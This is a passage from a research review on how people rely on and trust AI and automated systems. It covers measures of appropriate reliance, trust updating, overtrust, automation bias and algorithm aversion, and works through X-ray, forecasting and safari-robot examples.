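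Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and knows how often each is right in cases like this one. They define the reliance level as the probability of following the AI when it disagrees with the person, which is the switch rate. The appropriate level is the one at which the rational decision-maker would follow the AI. The method uses four scores:

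- R₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- R is the rational decision-maker's score when free to choose between the two answers in each case.
- Rₘ is the rational decision-maker's best score when they must follow the AI as often as the real person did.
- P is the real person's score.

The difference between R and R₀ is what a person and an AI could gain by combining their strengths. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of it:

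Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − P) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss from following it in the wrong cases.

In the X-ray example, suppose that 40 of the 60 disagreements concern sharp images and 20 concern blurred ones. The AI is right on 35 of the sharp images but only 5 of the blurred ones. A rational reader would follow the AI on every sharp image and their own judgment on every blurred one, which would make them right in 35 + 15 = 50 disagreements. Adding the 120 cases in which the reader and the AI were both right from the start gives 170 of 200, or 85%. This is 5 percentage points more than the 80% the reader would get by always following the AI.

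Reader A followed the AI in 52 disagreements. A rational reader who had to follow it equally often would do so on all 40 sharp images and 12 of the blurred ones, and would be right in 44 disagreements on average. Reader B followed the AI in 28 disagreements. A rational reader who had to follow it that often would do so only on sharp images, and would be right in 41 disagreements on average.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
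|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (67% is appropriate) | 87% | 47% |
| R₀ | 80% | 80% |
| R | 85% | 85% |
| Rₘ | 82% | 80.5% |
| P | 80% | 80% |
| Reliance loss | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Following the AI too seldom accounts for 90% of B's shortfall, while following it in the wrong cases accounts for 40% of A's. The example also shows that it is unfair to expect perfect scores on Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. Even the rational reader accepts 35 of 40 helpful suggestions (87.5%) and resists 15 of 20 harmful ones (75%), because image quality is only a rough guide to whether the reader or the AI is right.

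The result depends on what the rational reader can know. In many experiments every case is different, so researchers cannot count how often the AI was right in identical ones. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit by assuming that the rational decision-maker knows who is right in every case. In the X-ray example, this assumption raises R to 90% and Rₘ to 84% for both readers, and their losses no longer differ (0.6 and 0.4 for each). Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases, much like the sharp and blurred images, and they report that this limit supported the same conclusions in the experiments they reanalysed.

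One of those experiments used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The original researchers suspected that explanations didn't help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing poorly when to accept the AI's answer, so lowering people's general trust in the AI would not have fixed the main problem. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the rational decision-maker gained little from people's answers, so the experiment can hardly show whether people and AI do better together.

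The third reanalysis compared people who predicted whether an offender would be arrested again before seeing the AI's prediction, as in the judge-advisor procedure, with people who saw the AI's prediction from the start. People who decided first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first decision may therefore change the behaviour that researchers want to measure, and findings from such experiments may not apply to products that show their advice immediately.

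### Three definitions of appropriate reliance

Researchers have not settled on one measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments published since 2018 and found 22 that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. Sixteen reported accuracy, which cannot distinguish reader A from reader B. Twenty used some form of the judge-advisor procedure, and 20 tested novices, mostly paid online workers. Seven used a simulated AI system. The tasks included identifying birds and solving logic puzzles, so the results are weak evidence of how specialists behave when a mistake could harm a patient.

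Raees and Papangelis describe three competing views. Ten studies used the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final decision, so following wrong advice counts as overreliance even if the person had already reached the same wrong answer. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' view, which Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view. It excludes cases where the person's initial answer matched the advice. The remaining two used the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on people is beneficial or harmful. This view classifies all eight combinations of right or wrong initial answer, advice and final decision. It labels a change from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one "beneficial over-reliance", though the other two views count it as appropriate.

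These choices can produce very different figures from the same behaviour. The table gives three possible overreliance rates for the two readers, the last calculated with the formula in Raees and Papangelis's list of measures.

| How to calculate the overreliance rate | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 36 of 40 (90%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Harmful advice accepted ÷ cases where only the reader was first right | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
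| Harmful advice accepted ÷ all initial disagreements | 16 of 60 (27%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |

Reader B's overreliance rate is 60%, 20% or 7%, depending on the formula. The highest figure includes 20 cases in which B and the AI made the same mistake independently. The lowest would fall further if the AI gave helpful advice more often, even if B handled harmful advice the same way. An overreliance rate therefore means little unless researchers state what they divided by.

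### When nobody knows the right answer

Unlike agreement and switch rates, every measure of appropriate reliance requires a right answer, so Benk and Sokol's objection to calibration, that many decisions have no right answer, applies here too. They borrow a distinction from decision theory between small worlds, where people know the options and possible outcomes, and large worlds, where some of these, or even the person's own goals, are unclear or unknowable. They argue that researchers often turn a large-world problem into a small-world one so that they can score it, and that this removes the hard part of the decision.

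One reply is that researchers need to describe the decision better. Guo and colleagues' method can score consequences as well as correct answers. Suppose that in all 60 X-ray disagreements the AI reported a fracture and the reader did not. That would mean reader A missed 4 fractures and raised 16 false alarms, while B missed 16 fractures and raised 4 false alarms. If missing a fracture is five times as bad as a false alarm, A's errors add up to 36 points of harm and B's to 84. The readers are equally accurate, but A, who overrelies on the AI, does less than half as much harm as B.

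This reply also deals with part of Benk and Sokol's example of the hiker who was hurt on the shorter path. A designer could score the app on whether hikers arrive safely instead of on distance. Because Guo and colleagues judge decisions by their expected results, a hiker who made a good choice and then had bad luck would not count as relying on the app wrongly.

But someone still has to decide how bad each outcome is, and Benk and Sokol are right that a formula cannot do that for a person whose preferences are still forming. The method also lets the rational decision-maker choose only between the person's answer and the AI's, whereas the hiker could wait for the fog to clear and a doctor could order another scan. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a choice between two answers does not suit every real decision. The model could include more options, but only once somebody had thought of them,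 and Benk and Sokol think people most need support in finding options and clarifying their goals.

The lack of a right answer is especially clear when people consult chatbots about careers and relationships. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by whether users achieve the outcome they wanted. Users would be overrelying if they relied on the chatbot and didn't achieve it, and under-relying if they failed without the chatbot but would have succeeded by relying on it. But by this measure, someone who followed good advice and was unlucky would count as overrelying. Measuring under-reliance also requires knowing what would have happened if the user had relied on the chatbot.

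*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead examines how people facing personal and moral questions choose among AI advisors whose decisions and reasoning match their own values to different degrees. This match can explain which advisors people rely on, but it doesn't make the reliance appropriate, because an advisor may share a person's mistake.

Benk and Sokol suggest judging how people reach a decision, including whether they considered the right goals and chose a suitable strategy. They don't offer a way to score this, and they concede that many people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's decision a success. The existing measures can still cover part of such a decision. If software recommends surgery for a broken bone, researchers can test whether patients and doctors rely appropriately on its forecast of how well the bone will heal, but not whether a patient who prefers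 to avoid an operation was right to reject the recommendation.

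## How does trust change with experience, and when does it become excessive?

People start using a system with some expectation of how well it will work and revise it as they see the system succeed or fail. If they saw every outcome and judged each one correctly, their trust would gradually come to match the system's trustworthiness. Simple laboratory tasks come close to these conditions. In everyday use, errors can be rare, hidden or hard to recognise, so trust can rise above what a system deserves and stay there.

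### Trust before the first use

Before people use a system, their trust in it depends on their general disposition towards machines and on what they have heard about this one. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, argue that people with no evidence about a machine commonly assume it is perfect (the "perfect automation schema"), whereas they usually prefer to see how a stranger behaves before trusting them. One of their examples is ChatGPT, which many people trusted immediately, perhaps because it was so useful, but it turned out to invent references.

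Demonstrations and reviews also affect trust at first, but their influence soon fades. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat with a feeding robot during a four-week safari. Participants first watched a video of the robot preparing food well or badly and read enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. On a scale from 0 to 10, initial trust averaged 6.5 after the good demonstration and 3.5 after the bad one. The reviews made a smaller difference, with averages of 5.3 after enthusiastic reviews and 4.7 after disappointed ones. After one imagined week in which the robot worked, the gap between the demonstration groups shrank from 3.0 points to 0.8, and the reviews no longer made a measurable difference.

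### Updating after each success and failure

A simple rule shows how experience can replace first impressions:

New expectation = old expectation + r × (outcome − old expectation)

The outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, and r sets how much each outcome counts. Suppose r is 0.1 and a user expects the system to be right 95% of the time. A correct answer raises the expectation to 95.5%, while a wrong one lowers it to 85.5%. The error has the larger effect because it differs more from what the user expected. Trust in a reliable system can therefore fall faster than it grew, even if the user gives errors no extra weight. On average, each outcome closes a tenth of the gap between the expectation and the system's real accuracy.

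Srinivasan and Thomason tested a version of this rule in *Adjust for Trust* (2026), using the trust ratings people gave after each of 30 decisions with an AI assistant. The rule's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.43 in sessions they had not used to tune it. The best of their five methods reached 0.51, so trust follows outcomes only loosely.

Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* (2019), showed how quickly people can learn under good conditions. Thirty participants checked drinking glasses in an imaginary factory. They couldn't see the glasses, but a warning light came on when an automatic monitor classified one as faulty. They passed each glass or sent it for examination, learned its real condition, then rated their trust in the monitor and estimated its accuracy. Each person checked 30 glasses with each of seven monitors, whose accuracy ranged from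 30% to 90%.

After one glass, trust did not differ measurably between the monitors. After five glasses, average trust was higher for the more accurate monitors, and it levelled off after about 25 glasses. Participants' final estimates were close to the truth for the three best monitors but off by more than 10 percentage points for the three worst.

Trust rose over time for monitors that were right more than 70% of the time and fell for those that were right less often. Yu and colleagues suggest that designers treat 70% as a threshold. Under the updating rule, however, trust rises whenever a system does better than the user expected, so the threshold may reflect only what these participants expected of a warning light. Someone who expects a medical device to be nearly perfect could lose trust in one that is right 90% of the time.

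Participants also relied on monitors they considered poor. When they estimated a monitor's accuracy at 21 to 30%, they still followed it 82% of the time in the first five trials and 54% in the last five. Because there were only two options, anyone who gave that estimate should have done the opposite of what the monitor indicated. All participants had practised with a monitor that was always right, which may have encouraged them to follow the later ones.

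Trust can also recover from a failure. In a driving simulator, 31 people rode in an automated car on a motorway and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre. Average trust rose from 4.9 to 5.7 among the 15 whose car worked throughout. The other 16 experienced a malfunction halfway through, when the car slowed and stopped at the roadside. Their trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre and ended at 6.0.

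Trust may have recovered without becoming better calibrated. The second group had seen one more malfunction than the first but ended with slightly more trust. The stop was harmless. The groups were also so small that a lasting drop of almost half a point could have gone undetected. In a second experiment with 47 people, some drivers learned beforehand what could cause a malfunction and experienced one during practice. Their trust did not fall measurably after a later malfunction, and the warning had not measurably reduced it at the start either.

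### Errors too rare to learn from

Even the best monitor in the glass factory made three errors in 30 trials. Someone who uses a system that is right 99% of the time has a 74% chance of seeing no errors in 30 uses (0.99³⁰). For a system that is right 99.9% of the time, the chance is 97%. Most users of either system would have the same error-free experience, although one system fails ten times as often as the other.

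Fatal failures can be far rarer. In May 2016 a Tesla in Florida crashed into a turning truck, probably because its cameras did not distinguish the white trailer from the sky. Ullrich and colleagues recount that Tesla described this as the first such crash in 200 million kilometres. Someone who drives 20,000 kilometres a year would need 10,000 years to cover that distance, so drivers can't detect a risk this small from personal experience.

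Ullrich and colleagues designed their safari to show what happens when a failure follows a long run of successes. Each day, participants chose between an entertaining jungle trip and a dull drive to a village, where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat and call for help if it had not. The robot worked for three weeks and then failed on three consecutive days. Participants who went to the jungle on those days lost the cat.

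| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 (robot fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Of the 110 cats, 64 died (58.2%). If everyone had checked at random on 2.3 days a week, fewer than half would have died, so many participants probably checked very little. After three good weeks, the average participant had checked only about eight times. This was weak evidence that the robot was reliable, because a robot that fails on one day in five would pass eight checks 17% of the time.

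The cat and the holiday were imaginary, and people may take more risks with an imaginary pet than with a real one. Participants who owned pets lost the cat less often than those who didn't (51% against 63%), but this difference could be due to chance.

### Outcomes nobody sees

The participants found out whether the robot had fed the cat only if they checked. As their trust grew, they checked less, so they saw less evidence that could have corrected that trust. The number of checks fell by 28% between the first and third weeks.

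Suppose a user with an r of 0.1 initially expects a system to be right 95% of the time, but it is right 70% of the time. The table shows the user's average expectation under the updating rule in three situations.

| What the user notices | After 25 uses | After 100 uses |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome | 72% | 70% |
| One outcome in five | 85% | 73% |
| Every success, but only half of the errors, with the other half passing as successes | 86% | 85% |

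A user who sees few outcomes takes longer to correct their expectation of the AI's accuracy, but eventually does. This correction fails if the user mistakes errors for successes. When 30% of the answers are wrong and half of those seem right, the user's expectation settles at 85% instead of the true 70%, and more experience will not lower it.

Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that their participants, unlike most users, learned the correct answer after every decision. Without this feedback, people may judge an AI system by whether it agrees with them, and so count an answer that repeats their own mistake as correct.

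### Complacency

People have limited attention, and those who trust an automated system tend to focus on other tasks. Researchers call this complacency when it leads people to monitor the system too little. Checking a reliable system less often is sensible, unless the checks become too rare given the harm a missed failure could cause.

The safari reproduced this conflict by making the check boring and the alternative fun, so the fall in checks may reflect the appeal of the jungle as well as trust in the robot. Drivers face a similar choice when a car steers itself and they have a phone within reach. Ullrich and colleagues describe a Tesla driver in China who hit a parked car and admitted he had not been concentrating on the traffic. He thought he had bought a self-driving car that would identify and react to dangers, but the system needed constant supervision. Other customers in China said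 that salespeople had taken their hands off the wheel to show what the car could do. The driver therefore expected too much from the start, and because he wasn't watching, he was less likely to notice any smaller mistakes that might have lowered his expectations.

### Automation bias

People using an automated aid can also make mistakes through automation bias, the tendency to let automated suggestions replace their own search for information. They may follow a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it (a commission error) or miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error).

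Psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues used a basic flight simulator to look for these errors. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), half of their 80 student volunteers flew with an automated aid, and half used the flight instruments alone. The students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those without it. Although the aid was highly reliable, it made them worse at the task because they stopped doing some of the checking that the other group did throughout.

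Some people follow a wrong suggestion because they never look at the information that contradicts it. Others see that information and dismiss it, or look at it without taking it in. Adding a second person does not necessarily help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make commission errors (following a wrong suggestion) and omission errors (missing a problem the system didn't flag). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, possibly because a suggestion gives people something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to check when the system makes no suggestion.

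Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. They may have been more careful people, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable prevents errors. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. Someone who misremembers the evidence will find it hard to learn from the mistake.

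### Following a robot through smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues, in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), tested whether people would follow a robot that had recently made an obvious mistake. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016), a hidden researcher controlled the robot, which took some volunteers into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. While participants were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot then directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through.

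All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had seen it perform badly minutes earlier. In a further small test, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

The earlier mistake may still have lowered people's trust. Because everyone followed the robot, the experiment cannot show whether people who had seen it fail were more hesitant. Only 13 people had seen it fail, so the true share who would follow such a robot could plausibly be as low as 75%. Some participants may also have reasoned that an emergency robot could know the exits even if it was bad at finding meeting rooms.

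In the same researchers' earlier virtual simulations, people did not follow a robot that had performed badly. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that real danger may make people more willing to hand responsibility to a machine. But the experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the robot was physically present in only one of them.

### How current trust affects the next decision

Srinivasan and Thomason examined how a person's trust in an AI at one moment relates to their next decision. They used the judge-advisor procedure, showed the AI's confidence along with its answer, and revealed the correct answer after each final decision. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. Sixty members of the public answered school science questions in two versions of the experiment, and 20 doctors diagnosed fictional patients. The simulated AI was right 71% of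 the time in the diagnosis task and in one version of the science task. In the other science version, it was overconfident and was right 64% of the time.

When people disagreed with the AI, the share who switched to its answer rose steeply with the trust they had just reported (correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 across the three settings). At higher levels of trust, people also accepted more wrong answers (0.50 to 0.78) and rejected fewer correct ones (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations use averages at each level of trust, so they make individual decisions look more predictable than they are.

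Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The same pattern appeared when 30 people answered science questions with a real language model, the small Llama-3.1-8B. They accepted 56% of its wrong answers when their trust was above 8, and rejected 65% of its correct answers when their trust was below 5.

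Srinivasan and Thomason pooled decisions from different people, so part of the link may exist because trusting people generally accept more advice, not because each person becomes less careful as their trust rises. But another of their experiments suggests that high trust does reduce care. When they made people whose trust was above 8 wait ten seconds before deciding, overreliance fell, even though the pause gave them no new information.

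### When two AI teammates disagree

People can learn which AI systems deserve their trust when they see the results. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. Teams knew the agents only by nicknames and chose two as teammates for each game. On some questions, teams answered both before and after seeing each agent's answer, confidence and explanation. When the two agents disagreed, teams' success rate at picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

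Learning was slower when the agents could answer without permission. Teams could mute an agent that kept making mistakes, but 73% of muting decisions came later than they would have with perfect foresight. Even so, eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting.

With the agents' help, teams' accuracy rose from 43% to 82%. The table shows the errors they still made. The numbers of cases with errors are calculated from the percentages that Gor and colleagues report.

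| Situation | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Team first wrong, and an agent offered the right answer** | 998 | 39 missed (3.9%) |
| One agent repeated the team's wrong answer | 31 | 20 missed (64.5%) |
| No agent repeated it | 967 | 19 missed (2.0%) |
| **Team first right** | 666 | 11 misled (1.7%) |
| At least one agent gave the team's answer | 604 | 3 misled (0.5%) |
| Neither agent gave it | 62 | 8 misled (12.9%) |

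Gor and colleagues conclude that under-reliance was more common than overreliance, since teams missed help in 3.9% of 998 cases and were misled in 1.7% of 666. These rates are not comparable, because an agent could have helped in all 998 cases, but in at least 359 of the 666 both agents were right and could not have misled the team. Excluding those would raise the rate of being misled to at least 3.6%, about the same as the rate of missed help. The 998 and 666 cases also add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the dataset, so the exact counts may be wrong.

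Support from one agent led teams to keep their wrong answers. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases. Confident teams missed help in 16.9% of their cases, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams.

Gor and colleagues' detailed figures don't support their claim that more than 10% of teams abandoned a correct answer when both agents agreed on a wrong one. Teams were never misled in the 421 cases where they were first right and the agents agreed with each other. All 11 misled teams had agents that disagreed with each other. The figures do show that teams were more likely to give up a correct answer when neither agent backed it. That rate, 12.9%, comes from only 62 cases and could plausibly be between about 7% and 23%.

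### Why fluent errors are harder to catch

The warning light in the glass factory could only be on or off, and participants soon learned whether it had been right. A language model answers in fluent prose, often with reasons, and a wrong answer can sound as convincing as a right one. In one quiz question, teams had to find the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon, with 93% confidence. The other correctly answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence.

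If users mistake such errors for correct answers, their trust settles too high, as in the third row of the table on unseen outcomes. Overtrust can then grow even as a system becomes more accurate. Suppose an older system is wrong 30% of the time and users miss a fifth of its errors. They will overestimate its accuracy by 6 percentage points. If a newer system is wrong only 10% of the time but writes so well that users miss four-fifths of its errors, they will overestimate its accuracy by 8 points.

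Gor and colleagues measured which features of an explanation predicted that its answer was correct and which predicted that a team would choose it. How well the explanation showed an understanding of the question, as rated by another AI model, predicted whether the answer was correct with 76% accuracy, and the coherence of its reasoning did so with 72% accuracy, compared with about 59% for assuming that every answer was correct. But neither feature was among the best predictors of which explanation teams chose. Whether the explanation contained quotation marks predicted their choice with 70% accuracy, and how closely its wording resembled the question did so with 66% accuracy, although both were weak signs of a correct answer. Teams did respond to one useful feature, whether an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

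Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments also suggest that readable explanations can hide errors. They had GPT-4o write three or four sentences supporting every possible answer, so the simulated AI's wrong answers came with supporting explanations, just as its correct ones did. When doctors saw these explanations with every diagnosis, their decisions became less accurate overall. Showing the explanations only to people with low trust made decisions more accurate, probably because they had been rejecting too much good advice.

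Neither study varied fluency while keeping the content the same, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from fluency. The quiz agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best systems. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so users have fewer chances to learn to recognize them.

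## Why do people reject or abandon systems that work?

Experience can also turn people away from a system that does a job better than they do. Some never try it, some use it but override its advice, and others stop using it after a trial. These kinds of disuse have different causes, and researchers need different data to detect each one.

### Three kinds of disuse

In a survey of 149 professional forecasters cited in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), many either did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight. The paper also cites a survey of 240 firms, in which those that used algorithms made fewer forecasting errors. Better-run firms may be more likely to buy forecasting software, so this comparison doesn't show how much the other firms lost by not using algorithms.

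To detect overriding, researchers need a record of each recommendation, each decision and, ideally, each outcome. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes a study of teacher recruitment in Ghana in which AI alone did better than human evaluators with AI assistance. The evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations and went back to their own ways of grading, but a count of adopters would still have included all of them.

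Researchers can detect abandonment only by following the same people over time, or by comparing people who have seen a system perform with people who have not. A single usage figure can't distinguish abandonment from other kinds of disuse. If a hospital's staff act on 40% of a system's recommendations, 60% of the staff may never have switched it on, 60% may have tried it and stopped, or everyone may use it and reject 60% of its recommendations.

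### False alarms and misses

An alarm can sound when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a miss). Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and carrying on with other work while the alarm is silent "reliance", a narrower meaning than the usual one. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were wrong in 32 trials. The researchers told the last two groups which kind of error to expect.

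| | No aid | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were correct | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 72 (56%) | 8 of 8 |
| Silences that were correct | – | 40 of 40 | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 (56%) |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Sensitivity to failures, d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm missed failures still responded to it as fast as students with the perfect alarm did. They tracked the target less well, probably because they were also watching the gauge. Both reactions suited an alarm that gave no false alarms but often missed failures.

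False alarms affected performance more widely than misses did. Students whose system gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to true alarms as students with the perfect alarm. Their tracking was also worse before any alarm had sounded, even though their system had no misses. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses and may lower trust in the whole system. But this alarm sounded in 90% of trials, so the students may have been checking the gauge to prepare for the next one. The analysis included only seven or eight people per group. In another experiment, misses also reduced compliance, though by less than false alarms did.

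The students with false alarms were slower and less accurate than those with no aid. Switching off such an alarm would have been sensible and would not count as disuse.

False alarms don't always make people less likely to respond to later alarms. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014), in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, had 60 students operate a simulated drill with an alarm that signalled when to check a cart. The four versions of the alarm detected between 67% and 91% of full carts and sounded for 3% to 15% of carts that weren't full. Students responded to about 97% of alarms overall, with no measurable difference between versions. Zuniga and colleagues think the main reason is that students lost little by checking. The alarms were also right more often than not, and false alarms were far rarer than in the gauge experiment.

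### Losing confidence after a visible error

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if their own would be bigger. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) demonstrated this in *Algorithm Aversion* with forecasting experiments. In the first, 361 people predicted business students' percentile rank among their classmates. Some first made 15 practice forecasts, some saw a statistical model's forecasts, some did both and some did neither. Everyone who practised or saw the model's forecasts also learned the correct answers. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

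Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 using their own. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. On a scale from 1 to 5, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors did not measurably reduce people's confidence in themselves.

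Some of this loss of confidence was justified. The model was wrong by about 23 percentiles on average, while guessing the 50th percentile every time would give an average error of about 25 if the students were evenly spread. But people's own forecasts were wrong by about 27, so choosing them over the model was a mistake.

A second task used a much better model. People ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. The effect also appeared when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own work can't fully explain it. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and the 610 who saw the model do better than the human were still among the least likely to choose it.

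The updating rule from the previous section explains part of the result. People began with more confidence in the model than in themselves, so its errors surprised them more. But after seeing the model's results, people were about equally confident in both forecasters, and most of those who rated the two equally chose the human, so something besides expected accuracy must have influenced them.

### Confidence in one's own skill

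One such influence is how good people think they are at the task. In another of the 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues changed only the payment rule. Some participants earned money for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, while others had to meet stricter standards. The generous rule raised participants' average confidence in their own forecasts from 2.67 to 3.20 but left their confidence in the model almost unchanged. Participants under this rule chose the model less often, although the model would still have earned them more.

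Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the airline task to separate confidence in oneself from distrust of algorithms. Their 403 participants had not seen anyone's results. In one group, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's forecast, while in the other, only 66% chose it over their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, so the difference came from how they rated the human forecast.

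Expertise can also lead people to discount an algorithm's advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public. The professionals gave less weight to advice, whatever its source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. The accuracy comparison used only three events, so it depended heavily on how those events turned out.

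Correcting people's view of their own ability may therefore work better than explaining the system. Irlenbusch describes experiments by Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler in which managers overestimated their ability to choose good job candidates. Feedback on their own errors made them delegate more decisions to a hiring algorithm, but explaining how the algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics did not increase acceptance.

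### The wish to keep control

People may also reject a system because it would take the decision away from them. In their 2018 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a mathematics test and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept every forecast unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts.

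Participants who could adjust every forecast changed each one by less than 5 percentiles on average. People's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse, but here the option to adjust improved overall accuracy because many more people used the model. In a later experiment in the paper, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to how many people chose the model. Designers may therefore be able to give users a little control without losing much accuracy.

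*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) examined how much people value control compared with a better result. Participants chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Either one might promise a good or a poor result, and might give advice or carry out its own decision. Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

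| Experiment | Average preference when the algorithm offered a poor or a good result | Average preference when the algorithm decided or only advised |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary investment, 211 people | 2.57 or 4.97 | 3.49 or 3.99 |
| Investment of a real £1, 210 people | 3.07 or 5.11 | No measurable difference |
| Imaginary dating service, 210 people | 2.89 or 4.19 | 2.66 or 4.36 |

Control hardly mattered for investments, but in dating it mattered slightly more than accuracy. Schaap and colleagues conclude that the value of control depends on the setting. The size of the benefits may also have played a part. The investments offered a return of either 3% or 21%, while the dating service's matches were either 75% or 95% accurate. People who want control might still give it up for a sevenfold difference in returns, but not for a smaller difference.

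The alternatives in the two sets of experiments also differed. People who rejected Dietvorst and colleagues' model did the task themselves, whereas Schaap and colleagues' participants had to choose one of two helpers. Control may matter most when people could do the job alone. Irlenbusch cites experiments in which people delegated too little to both human agents and AI, even when the agents were clearly better. This suggests that some apparent aversion to algorithms is a reluctance to hand over decisions to anyone.

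### When people prefer algorithms

Many people give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. Those who thought the estimate came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. The same preference, which the researchers call algorithm appreciation, appeared in predictions about songs' popularity and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics to predict the attraction result, and on average the academics expected the opposite.

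Logg and colleagues' results don't contradict the 2015 findings, because their participants had not seen the algorithm make a mistake. People can also give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, an algorithm combined 314 people's estimates, so participants would have done best to adopt its answer completely. They moved only about a third of the way towards it, though this was further than they moved towards one person's advice.

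*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and don't think the task calls for personal treatment, and that they otherwise prefer humans. MIT Sloan reports that the review tested this on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and gives sales forecasting as a task for which people tend to prefer AI. By the same reasoning, patients who believe that AI ignores what is unique about them would prefer a human, however accurate they thought the AI was.

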